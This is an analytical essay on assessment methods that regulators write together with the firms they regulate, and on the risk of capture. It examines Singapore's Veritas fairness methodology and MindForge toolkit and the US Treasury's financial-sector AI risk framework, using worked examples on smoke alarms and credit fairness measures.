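# Assessment methods written jointly by regulators and industry, and their record on independence

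## What does it mean for a regulator and an industry to write a test together?

Regulators test cars, aircraft, banks and, lately, AI systems before trusting them with the public's safety or savings. Each test follows an assessment method, a written procedure that sets what the tester examines, which measure and threshold apply, who does the work and what they must report. Officials sometimes write this procedure alone, but they often write it with the firms whose products will have to pass, a practice called co-development. This is attractive because the firms know far more than the officials about what is being tested, but dangerous because the firms also have a financial stake in the result.

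### Why officials need the firms

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, gives two reasons why the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drafts rules with industry. The first is that a company knows how its plants run, whether a given piece of pollution equipment will work once installed, and what its engineers have already tried. In a remark Wagner takes from research by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, an EPA official said that if the agency worked from textbooks alone, it would write rules that were "ridiculous because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". The second reason is that American firms can sue to overturn a rule, and technical facts the agency missed strengthen their case, so even staff who distrust industry's claims seek its help early. One company official described leading a nine-month effort to write a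 300-page draft regulation and presenting it to the agency well before the agency's own process began. The official said it had "a tremendous impact".

The gap in knowledge between regulators and industry is probably wider for new technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites earlier work on agencies that lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, and that turn to the industry's experts for guidance. Dickinson, a law professor, takes this as a reason to write few technology-specific rules and to rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury. The position is coherent, but that law mostly applies after harm has occurred. A supervisor who must decide this year whether a bank holds enough capital can't wait for a lawsuit. Somebody has to write the test, and the firms will usually be involved.

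### Writing, running, paying, judging

The complaint that an industry "tests itself" may refer to any of four jobs: writing the method, running the test, paying for it, or judging the result. Co-development concerns only writing the method. Delegation means that the authority lets the firm, or someone the firm hires, run the test, whoever wrote the method. Under pure self-regulation, firms do all four jobs. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes an intermediate arrangement called enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state ratifies them, then enforces them when the firm's own enforcement fails.

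| Arrangement | Writes the method | Runs the test | Pays | Judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Authority | Authority | Taxpayers, or firms through fees | Authority |
| Co-development | Authority and firms together | Open | Open | Open, usually the authority |
| Delegation | Open | The firm, or someone it hires | Usually the firm | Authority, often on the firm's evidence |
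| Enforced self-regulation | Firm, with state approval | Firm | Firm | Firm first, then the state |
| Self-regulation | Firms | Firms | Firms | Firms |

Most of the confusion starts with the "open" cells. Whether a test is sound depends on who runs it and who picks the samples, as well as who wrote it. Officials can write a test alone and still end up with a worthless one if the firm picks the samples, whereas a jointly written test can be sound if government inspectors run it on samples they bought themselves. Real schemes also mix these jobs. A bank that builds the internal model behind its own capital requirement does much of the writing as well as the running, and an AI developer that pays its outside evaluator raises a question about money regardless of who drafted the evaluation.

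### Five places where influence can enter

In an invented example, an authority wants to know whether household smoke alarms go off in time, and ten manufacturers each sell one model. In the authority's first draft of the test, inspectors buy the alarms in shops, expose each one five times to a flaming fire and five times to a smouldering fire, and record its slowest response. An alarm passes if that response comes within 60 seconds of smoke reaching it. The authority publishes every response time, and six of the ten models fail.

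Then the manufacturers' engineers join the drafting group. They point out that smouldering fires are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so the group narrows the *scope* to flaming fires, and the number of failing models drops from six to three. A single slow trial may be a fluke, so the group changes the *measure* from the slowest response to the average, which leaves two failures. Sensors vary a little from unit to unit, so the group sets the *threshold* at 75 seconds, and only one model fails. Shop stock may have sat for months in a damp warehouse, so the *data* will come from fresh units that the manufacturers choose and send in, and every model passes. Finally, the engineers say that response times are commercially sensitive, so the authority agrees to limit its *reporting* to a list of approved models, and buyers can no longer tell a 20-second alarm from a 74-second one.

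Nobody in this story lied, and a competent engineer could defend each request. One or two of the changes may even have improved the test, since failing it means little if a smouldering fire produces different results every time. But all five changes made the test easier to pass, which is a warning sign. The engineers could also have told the authority that its laboratory smoke was nothing like the smoke from a burning sofa. Officials could hardly have made that correction alone, and it might have caused more alarms to fail. Co-development is worth having when the group also makes corrections of that kind.

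### How an industry might bend a test

The Chicago economist George Stigler would have expected the alarm makers to win. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, though he allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He argued that industries want four things from the state: cash, barriers against new rivals, measures that hurt substitute products (such as margarine, for butter makers), and help with fixing prices.

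Stigler's example was the limits that American states set on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where more roads had a good surface. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. This is decent evidence that economic interests influenced a technical standard. But the result for roads fits a public-interest explanation just as well, because heavy trucks break up bad roads, as Stigler noted.

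Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article now identified with it. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in the online publication ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The part that holds up best when applied to tests is Stigler's argument that industries use regulation to keep out new rivals. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, who thinks that rules with real safety benefits can still hurt competition, because large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators. A jointly written test can therefore favour the firms that wrote it by being too expensive for others as well as by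 being too easy, so its apparent strictness is little evidence of who got their way.

Stigler's regulators respond to political power, but the *information capture* that Wagner describes can happen to officials who are determined to resist. Wagner defines it as the use of excessive information, and of the cost of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulatory decision. American law requires an agency to consider everything that anyone submits, but doesn't require submissions to be short. As the file grows, groups with small budgets drop out, and the agency hears mainly from those who can afford to stay. Wagner adds that this can happen even if no firm is trying to manipulate anyone.

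Wagner's figures come from a preliminary study of EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before publishing a proposal, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts per rule with industry, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Between proposal and final rule, it made an average of more than ten changes that weakened the rule and two that strengthened it. Some of the weakening changes may have corrected plain mistakes, but the count doesn't separate these out. Wagner limits the claim to rules that get little press coverage, because public-interest groups do take part in well-known ones. That limit rarely excludes test procedures, which nearly always get little coverage.

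Newer evidence on AI complicates this a little. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, went through 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI and extracted the sources that each one cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. I'd not read too much comfort into

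 that, since Wagner finds most of the trouble earlier, in the meetings and shared drafts before anything goes out for comment. A firm's private knowledge of its own product also has no citation to count.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that officials lean toward the views of people they see as their own kind, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. He calls the result *cultural capture*. His evidence comes partly from laboratory games and partly from anecdote. In one game, experimenters named some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. In one anecdote, staff of the new US consumer finance bureau were making their first visit to a large bank in 2010, and a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of them. The person worked for the bank's own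 regulator, but replied, "No, I'm one of you." A drafting group that meets for a year or two gives officials plenty of time to develop this kind of loyalty. It is very hard to show whether they did in any given case, as Kwak fully concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016).

### What it takes to prove capture

Capture, broadly, is the steady bending of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, by the industry's own influence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people allege it far too easily, and they ask an accuser to show three things:

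- an account of the public interest that someone could challenge and refute
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- action by the industry, with intent, that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift

Showing that an industry had a motive and gained from a rule is not enough to prove capture. Any rule moves money around, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. The standard of proof is so strict that Carpenter and Moss find evidence of the industry's intent elusive even in the case they think comes closest to meeting it, the old US airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board. By Stigler's count, the board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

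In the smoke alarm case, an accuser would need to argue that the public interest includes waking people during smouldering fires, show that the final method dropped those fires, and produce evidence such as a memo in which a manufacturer pressed for the change because its alarm was slow. The list of authors would establish none of this. A later fire death wouldn't prove the accusation either, because a reasonable method can be followed by a bad outcome, a point Kwak makes about the deregulation that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The industry may also be divided. Insurers and makers of safety equipment have pushed for tough standards because they profit from them.

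The strict standard of capture, which requires intent, will tend to miss the influences most likely to act on a technical drafting group. Wagner's mechanism needs no intent, and Kwak says that cultural capture need not be capture in the strict sense. Intent matters when judging the industry's conduct, but it makes no difference to someone asleep in a house with a slow alarm, and a method can be found defective without accusing anybody. Carpenter and Moss also allow for degrees of capture. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation.

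### The case for cooperating anyway

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that some mixture of state regulation and self-regulation is inevitable, so the useful question is which mixture to choose. They want regulators to begin with persuasion and keep harsher measures in reserve, in what they call an enforcement pyramid. They argue that the more severe the sanction at the top, the less often the regulator will need it.

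Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) accept in *Tripartism* that the conditions in which officials and firms learn to cooperate are often the same ones in which capture and corruption grow. The standard remedies, which are to rotate staff, limit their discretion and give each agency several industries to oversee, also damage cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose giving public-interest groups real power in the process as a third party. In his web summary, *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite says more bluntly that without a third party, regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power".

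A third party may not have to be present all the time to have influence. *Tripartism* gives an example from Australia in the early 1980s, when the national federation of consumer groups could choose representatives for the committees that wrote product standards. It had the resources to sit on only about 50 at a time. On some others it declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew that consumers might still join. Ayres and Braithwaite think this threat accounts for much of the effect. They also quote an opposing view, that only actual participation counts. Wagner's 0.7 contacts per rule makes that view hard to dismiss, because the threat doesn't restrain firms that know no one has the resources to take the seat.

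Other critics doubt the scheme more generally. *Tripartism* itself describes its case as "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that the two authors underrate how subtle interest groups' influence can be. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that such collaboration works only under narrow conditions, including that the issue is local and the groups are already willing to cooperate. A national or international test method for a complex product is far from a local issue.

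### Four questions to put to any method

Reiss (2012) suggests that scholars stop name-calling and find out when close ties between regulator and industry serve the public interest and when they undermine it. For a test, the answer depends largely on independence, meaning whether the people who write or run it can reach and publish an unwelcome result without the tested firm being able to prevent or punish it. Four questions help to settle this from the record, without guessing at motives, for both bank models and AI evaluations.

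1. Does the method predict outcomes? An outcome check compares what the test predicted with what happened later. If homes with approved alarms see as many deaths as homes with rejected ones, the method has failed, however fair the drafting was. The check is slow, and somebody has to keep the records.

2. Does anyone ever fail? A test that everyone passes may reflect a good industry or an empty procedure. It helps to know whether firms had to redesign anything in order to pass, and whether products failed under earlier drafts.

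3. Can outsiders repeat it? A university laboratory with the published procedure and an alarm from a shop should get roughly the official result. Where it can't, because the samples or the scores are secret, the public has only the word of the people who ran the test.

4. Can the authority change the method against the firms' wishes? This takes legal power, and also staff who understand the product well enough to know what to change. If the fire service reports that smouldering fires are killing people, the authority must be able to put them back into the test while the manufacturers are still objecting.

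## What did Singapore's consortium of banks build, and how does its fairness assessment work?

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and supervises its banks, insurers and brokers. Since 2018 it has worked with those firms on a list of principles for AI, then on a method for testing whether an AI system treats customers fairly, and most recently on a handbook for managing AI risk in general. MAS and the firms published the fairness method with worked cases and software, and were unusually frank in saying that the bank chooses the measure of fairness.

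### From 14 principles to a piece of software

In November 2018 MAS published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), 14 of them by the count of the law firm Linklaters. It drew them up with Singaporean and international financial firms and AI experts. McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, writes that MAS wanted to address the ethical risks of AI and, in doing so, to encourage firms to adopt it. Four of the principles concern fairness:

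- Decisions made with AI should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, "unless these decisions can be justified".
- A firm should be able to justify using personal attributes, such as nationality, as inputs.
- It should regularly review its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias.
- It should regularly review the decisions too, to check that the models behave as intended.

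The principles don't define a systematic disadvantage or name a way to measure one, so a bank's data team could agree with all of them and still not know what to do. To turn them into a procedure, MAS announced a consortium called Veritas in November 2019. *Singapore central bank reports successful first phase of ethical AI project*, an MAS release carried by Finextra, describes the aim as a "verifiable way" for firms to build the principles into their systems, which leaves open who would do the verifying.

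The consortium began in 2020 by working only on fairness, in two uses of AI in banking, scoring applicants for credit and choosing which customers to market to. In January 2021 it published a white paper on the method and another on the two cases, along with computer code. In February 2022, when it had 27 members, it published five more white papers, which extended the work to ethics, accountability and transparency. The announcement of those papers, carried by Mondo Visione (2022), also introduced the first version of the Veritas Toolkit, the software firms use to apply the method. By June 2023 the consortium had 31 members and had released version 2.0, which improved the fairness assessment and added the other three subjects, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*.

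### Who did the writing

Six organisations wrote most of the fairness method, and the rest of the consortium reviewed it. McCalman, whose employer was one of the six, lists them as the non-profit research body Gradient Institute, the AI company Element AI, the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs Singapore, the consultancy EY, and the banks HSBC and UOB. *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021), a set of slides by an MAS official, describes a more formal division of labour for the second phase. Lead members developed the cases, other financial firms supplied knowledge of the business, advisory members reviewed the white paper, and facilitators ran the programme. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with the consultancy Accenture to refine the fairness method and apply it to life insurance underwriting.

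Banks and insurers helped to write the test that they would apply to their own models, which makes this co-development in the full sense. The Gradient Institute was an exception because it had no loan book to protect, and some of the method's more demanding ideas come from work it took part in.

The people whom the models score seem to have had no representation. Linklaters describes the Veritas members as financial institutions, consultancies and technology companies, and the members of the later project, MindForge, as banks, insurers, capital markets firms, industry associations, and technology and consulting partners. A consumer association or a debt charity would fit none of those categories. Ayres and Braithwaite would have wanted such a group to take part and have real power. Its absence matters more for fairness than for the crash strength of a bumper, because much of the work is deciding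 what counts as harm to a borrower. A researcher can reason well about that, but someone who has been refused a loan might identify different harms.

### Eighteen questions in five parts

The method consists of 18 questions in five parts, with long guidance notes. The people who design, build and operate an AI system write the answers, and an assessor then judges how closely the system follows the four fairness principles.

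| Part | What the firm does | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A. Objectives and context | States what the system is for, whom it affects, and what fairness should mean for it | The fairness objective and the groups to compare |
| B. Bias in data and models | Looks for ways in which past data or the model could build in unintended bias | Which data to examine, and how |
| C. Disadvantage | Calculates how the benefits and harms fall on each group | The measure, and how large a gap is acceptable |
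| D. Personal attributes | Defends any use of attributes such as nationality | Which attributes to use, and the argument for them |
| E. Monitoring | Explains how staff will watch the system once it is running | The monitoring plan |

The consortium's marketing case was HSBC's simulated system for deciding who should receive offers of unsecured loans, which two lawyers, Jamieson and Lai, summarise in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (2021). In part A, the team noted that foreign nationals had historically won approval for loans less often, so a model that learned from those records might disadvantage them further. The simulation produced a higher rejection rate for foreign nationals when the system ignored nationality, so in part D the team could justify keeping nationality in the data. For part E, HSBC suggested an analysis before each campaign, monitoring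 of the system's output during it, and a review by senior managers afterwards.

The measure in part C was stricter than one might expect from a group of lenders. McCalman, who worked on the marketing case with HSBC and Firemark Labs, explains that the team started from the principle that if an advertisement causes someone to take out a loan, the marketing system bears some of the responsibility for the loan's effects on them. The team therefore measured how much the marketing raised the default rate above that of customers who had applied unprompted, both overall and for groups at particular risk. A marketing department working alone would more likely have counted how many people in each group received the offer. The method does not require other banks to choose an equally strict measure.

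That freedom is deliberate. McCalman says the system's owners are asked to "stake a claim" about what fairness requires, and gives hiring as an example. One employer may use gender quotas to counter past discrimination, while another hides each applicant's gender from the recruiters. Both call the result fair, and no formula can show which is right. Under the method, the firm therefore chooses the fairness objective, and the assessor can judge from evidence whether the system meets it.

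McCalman calls this assessor independent. But in Li's diagram of the process, the analysis ends in a "self-assessment report" with feedback from internal stakeholders, and any external reporting comes after that. The method is also designed to fit into the checks that banks already run on their own models. So the assessor can be a bank employee from another department, independent only of the team that built the system. Such a person may well reach an unwelcome conclusion, but the bank decides whether to publish it.

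The firm also decides how much testing to do. A large bank may run hundreds of models, many of them small experiments, and fully assessing each one would be unmanageable. The method therefore allows a bank to sort its systems by risk, ask fewer questions about the less risky ones, and exempt some altogether. Swiss Re has also argued for lighter assessment on grounds of cost. Lighter assessment is reasonable, but a bank that misjudges a system's risk, or would rather not examine it, can keep that system out of the full test.

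A bank using Veritas decides the scope, measure, threshold, data and reporting of its assessment from the start, whereas the smoke alarm manufacturers had to argue for each change to those parts of their test.

### The same loans, judged by different measures

An invented example shows how much depends on part C. A bank's credit model handles 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 700 applicants are creditworthy, meaning they would repay. The model approves 560 of them, along with 40 who would not repay. In group B, 500 are creditworthy, and the model approves 380 of them, along with 70 who would not repay.

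| Measure | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants approved | 560 of 700 (80%) | 380 of 500 (76%) | 0.95 |
| Share of rejected applicants who were creditworthy | 140 of 400 (35%) | 120 of 550 (22%) | 0.62 |

*Demographic parity* compares approval rates for all applicants. One common threshold is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. This bank's ratio is 0.75, so it fails. *Equal opportunity* compares approval rates among creditworthy applicants only. On this measure, the same lending decisions give a ratio of 0.95, and the bank comfortably passes the same threshold. If the bank wrote in part A that both groups should have equal access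 to credit, it has a problem to fix, but if it wrote that people who would repay should have an equal chance of a loan, it has a good result to report to its board.

A bank could choose either measure honestly. A lender with perfect foresight, approving every creditworthy applicant and nobody else, would approve 70% of group A and 50% of group B. That is a ratio of 0.71, which is worse on demographic parity than the fallible bank in the table. To pass, the lender would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank. The case against equal opportunity is that it takes the difference between 700 and 500 creditworthy applicants as given, even if group B has fewer because employers underpay its members or banks refused them credit in the past.

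In the last row of the table, group A is the one with grounds for complaint. Of the people the bank turned away, more than a third in group A would have repaid, compared with about a fifth in group B.

Equal opportunity is also hard to measure in lending, because a bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to. The bank itself estimates how many of the applicants it rejected were creditworthy. Suppose that 100 of the people it rejected in group B as bad risks would have repaid. Group B then has 600 creditworthy applicants, of whom the bank approved 63%. The ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.79, and the bank now fails the measure it passed before.

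The threshold is no better justified. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used open-source fairness library, warns that misuse of such measures is very common and singles out the four-fifths rule. This bank would pass on both of the first two measures with a threshold of 0.7 and fail on both with 0.97. McCalman wrote that, as of 2021, no jurisdiction had specified which fairness measures to use in which circumstances.

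### What the toolkit decides and what it leaves open

The software calculates fairness measures from a model's predictions and the actual outcomes, after the user chooses which groups to protect and sets a fairness threshold. In the demonstration for version 1.0, on PyPI's *veritastool* page, the protected attributes are sex and marital status, the measure is equal opportunity and the threshold is 0.43. The demonstration for version 2.0.2, copied on Socket's *veritastool* page, sets the threshold at 80. The developers don't explain either number on those pages, and users can change both. Users can also let the software select the main fairness measure or write their own measures.

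Before its test begins, the version 1.0 demonstration merges two of the marital status codes into a third, leaving only two classes. This is harmless in a tutorial, but in a real assessment, merging a small group into a large one could hide the people a model treats worst.

However, the toolkit makes it hard for a bank's own staff to overlook poor results on measures they didn't choose. Its evaluation command calculates every built-in performance and fairness measure and highlights the chosen one, so an analyst at the bank in the example would see the poor result on demographic parity next to the good one on equal opportunity. Other commands estimate how much accuracy the bank would give up for more fairness, and how much each protected attribute contributes to the result. Version 2.0 can also look for the variables behind a bias and test ways of reducing it. A final command saves everything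 to a single file.

That file would be very useful to an outsider because it would show the measures the bank passed over as well as the one it chose. Anyone can download and inspect the code for free, but nobody outside the bank can run it on the data on the bank's applicants. An outside laboratory can therefore check the code's arithmetic but not the bank's result.

### What is known about its use

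The public case studies used synthetic or open data. According to McCalman, this was because a full assessment discloses a system's objectives, performance and customer profiles, which are sensitive for the bank and may be covered by privacy law. To keep the public examples realistic, the banks on the team also assessed similar, real systems of their own internally. Jamieson and Lai wrote in 2021 that it was not yet clear how the fairness principles would work beyond simulated studies.

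After the 2022 white papers, the consortium planned pilots with selected members to integrate the method with their existing governance, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*. Such a pilot can show that the method fits a bank's procedures, but it provides little evidence of whether customers get fairer decisions. The consortium's growth from 27 members to 31 is also weak evidence of fairer decisions, since a firm can join without changing its models.

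MAS has better access to the banks than anyone else. It published a paper on fairness practice in 2022 and reviewed the major banks' use of AI in 2024, and its later guidelines build on that review, as Fintech News Singapore reports. A supervisor's review can establish which policies, committees and tests the banks have, but someone would have to go through the loan records to find out whether those tests changed anyone's chance of a loan.

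None of these accounts of Veritas reports a live system that failed the assessment, or a check of whether the method improved outcomes. MAS could compare lenders that adopted the method with lenders that didn't, and see whether the gap in approvals between similar applicants from different groups narrowed faster at the adopters. For marketing systems, it could track the default rates of customers who borrowed after receiving an offer. Some bank may have failed a system privately and then repaired or scrapped it, as the method intends, but without published results the public can't tell that bank from one whose assessor approves everything.

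It is unclear what would count as failing the assessment. The assessor judges the degree of alignment with principles, and the first principle permits a systematic disadvantage if the firm can justify it. The method allows a bank with a ratio of 0.75 to change its model, change its measure or write a justification.

### The case for letting banks choose

The most practical defence is that Veritas was voluntary, so it needed the banks' consent. MAS could have picked a measure and a threshold in 2019 and invited banks to test themselves against it. Many would probably have declined, and those that accepted would have had little reason to give researchers access to their systems. Instead, banks lent staff to the project for a year and ran assessments on their own models.

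The method also gave firms a starting point. According to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness*, MAS began by asking what a bank should actually do if society demands that its use of AI be fair. Banks already checked their models, but focused on financial harm. Under Veritas, a team has to write down who might be hurt, what fairness would require, and what evidence would show that the system provides it. These answers can turn out to be wrong, but writing them down is still an improvement on never considering the questions. The bank gets this benefit even if nobody outside it sees the answers.

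McCalman's more philosophical argument, that no single measure suits every system, is correct. The example of the lender with perfect foresight shows that a universal rule of demographic parity would sometimes do damage. But this means only that the measure should vary from one system to another, not that the bank should choose it. MAS could set one measure for credit cards and another for mortgages, or a panel that included borrowers could recommend them. McCalman partly anticipates this objection, and suggests sharing parts of an assessment with affected people, ethics panels, regulators or the public, so that they can dispute the bank's idea of fairness. Gradient Institute's *Enabling financial institutions to evaluate AI for ethical outcomes* likewise expresses the hope that firms will publish some or all of their assessments. The argument for letting the bank choose depends heavily on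 firms doing so, because outsiders can't contest a claim they can't read.

### The handbook and the 2026 guidelines

If a voluntary method is a way of teaching firms to test, one would expect the authority to ask for more once they had learned. MAS now does, but it mostly asks for better management rather than a particular test.

The newer work began with Project MindForge, another consortium, which published a white paper on the risks and opportunities of generative AI for banks in May 2024. On 20 March 2026 MAS released the project's AI Risk Management Toolkit, the work of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit is mainly a set of documents. A handbook explains how to put AI risk management into practice, with case studies from participating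 firms. A shorter version for executives covers 17 "considerations", including the board's responsibilities, an inventory of AI uses, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. As Linklaters lists them, none of the 17 includes a measure or a pass mark. In this respect the handbook is less like a test than the fairness method was, although it covers many more topics, including AI agents.

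MAS issued the final text of its own guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Benicia Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that firms should meet two of the sections from October 2027 and another two by October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first two cover oversight and risk management systems, and the other two cover controls over the life cycle of each AI system and staff capability. In the draft, fairness was among the life-cycle controls, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). If the final text kept it there, supervisors will begin to expect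 fairness controls of every firm almost exactly ten years after the FEAT principles appeared.

The handbook follows the guidelines closely in outline. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* briefing divides the draft guidelines into oversight, risk management systems and policies, life-cycle controls, and capability and capacity, and the final version keeps those divisions. The handbook's 17 considerations run in much the same order, from the board to policies and inventories, then through an AI system's life cycle from design to monitoring, and finally to staff skills and support. MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) also describes the two as aligned, and Linklaters says the executive handbook is meant to support the guidelines' implementation.

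It's harder to tell who influenced whom. MAS published its draft before the toolkit came out, which suggests that the consortium fitted its handbook to MAS's plan. But MAS was still considering comments on the draft when it released the toolkit, and it had been working with the industry on these subjects for years, so each could easily have influenced the other. A list of the passages that MAS tightened or loosened between the draft and the final text, with the comments that prompted each change, would be better evidence than shared headings. Wagner made this kind of count for air pollution rules.

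MAS said that respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for guidelines based on principles and proportionate to risk. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, began its reply by strongly supporting MAS's objective. Firms naturally like rules that leave the details to them, and such rules may also be sensible for a sector that ranges from global banks to small payment companies. The details then end up in the handbook, so a bank that wants to know how to satisfy a general expectation about AI will look there and find guidance that firms like itself helped to write.

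MAS is handling AI agents in a similar way. In July 2026 it began working with financial firms on safeguards for them (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*), and it plans to consult the sector in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. In November the Future of Finance Institute, a new body founded by MAS, started work on good practices for deploying agents and on AI risk management. Its stated aim is to speed up the adoption of new financial technology (MAS, 2026, *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance*). Its interim chief executive is Alan Lim, who heads the MAS office for financial infrastructure and AI (Tan Nai Lun, 2026, *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*). ASIFMA had addressed its comments on the draft guidelines to him in January.

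The same few officials are now promoting AI in finance, writing guidance on good practice with the firms that use it, and receiving the industry's comments on the rules. Nothing about this is improper, and a small country has only so many people who understand both banking and AI. Kwak's account of cultural capture is a reason to watch this arrangement, but it doesn't prove anything about it.

MAS has an advantage over many co-developing authorities because it supervises these banks and can demand information from them. It could ask each large lender for the Veritas Toolkit file on its main consumer credit model, with all the measures included, and compare the files. It could do this without first deciding what fairness means.

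## Who wrote the US financial sector's AI risk framework, and what does it ask of banks?

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, the American counterpart to Singapore's MindForge handbook. It is a voluntary list of 230 "control objectives", each a policy, process or safeguard that a firm using AI should have in place. It is based on a general AI risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. In its announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector*, the Treasury promised help in protecting consumers and "quicker and more widespread adoption of AI in the financial sector".

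### The firms held the pen

A public committee and a private council jointly ran the AI Executive Oversight Group, which produced the framework. A Treasury official chairs the public committee, which consists of 18 federal and state regulatory bodies, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. The private council, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, has more than 70 members, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard. More than 100 financial firms and associations, from credit unions to multinational banks, took part in the work, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026).

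The committees credited the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, as a co-author. CISA's official list, *Financial Services Sector*, shows that the institute is itself a member of the private council. Its founder, Josh Magri, previously oversaw regulatory and advocacy work on technology at the Bank Policy Institute, according to a biography from ASIFMA. The Bank Policy Institute represents the leading American banks, and one of its staff is the council's vice-chair.

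One bank, PNC, had people in all three bodies. Its chief executive belonged to the oversight group, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*. PNC's Deborah Guild chairs the council, and the bank's security chief joined the institute's board in 2023, as Mitchell (2023) reported in *Financial sector's Cyber Risk Institute adds security veterans to board of directors*.

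The regulators sat on the oversight group, and KPMG credits NIST with a "pivotal role". So the framework was still co-developed, but the institute publishes it and hosts the files on its own website.

Consultants also helped to write it. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* calls the firm a "key contributor and author" and lists "expert advisors, and tool providers" among the participants. Its brochure invites banks to "work with authors behind the Framework", and offers to assess a bank with the questionnaire, find the gaps and design the missing controls. The guide to the control objectives runs to more than 400 pages, with five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective. A firm that sells this kind of help earns more from a long document than a short one. This incentive matters even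 if the consultants padded nothing, because firms that sell compliance work have little reason to argue for less of it.

### From questionnaire to evidence

A firm begins with a questionnaire about six subjects, including the effect of AI on its business, its use of other companies' AI and the sensitivity of its data. Its answers place it in one of four stages, which KPMG describes roughly as follows.

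| Stage | Role of AI in the business | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | No part in critical functions or decisions | Older systems, no modern AI |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks only | Isolated applications, no sensitive data |
| Evolving | Influences some outcomes, but not critical decisions | Wider use, no models built in-house |
| Embedded | Works autonomously in critical functions | Sensitive data or in-house models, across the firm |

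A firm at the Initial stage must meet 21 control objectives, and a firm at the Embedded stage must meet all 230. The stage describes the whole firm, whereas Veritas has a bank sort its AI systems one by one. A small bank that buys a single model to decide on loans is hard to place because the model's role fits the last stage, but the bank has as little other AI as a firm at the second. The bank fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has some say in how much of the framework applies to it.

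Under objective GV-1.1.1, for example, which covers legal and regulatory compliance, this bank should identify the laws, contracts and other requirements that apply to its AI, build them into its policies and operations, and verify that it keeps complying as they change. It then chooses controls, such as a quarterly review by its lawyers, and collects evidence that they work.

U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services* (2026) includes a similar objective for cybersecurity, in the same format. The suggested evidence for it includes a policy with its approval history, a tracker of legal changes, board minutes, organisation charts, and a table of responsibilities. For the loan model, the bank would probably file a policy that mentions fair-lending law, a log showing that someone read the latest amendment, and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it. These documents could all be in order even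 if the model rejected good applicants from one neighbourhood at twice the usual rate. A conscientious bank would examine the model's decisions to "verify" compliance, but GV-1.1.1 doesn't specify which comparison to make or how large a gap is too large.

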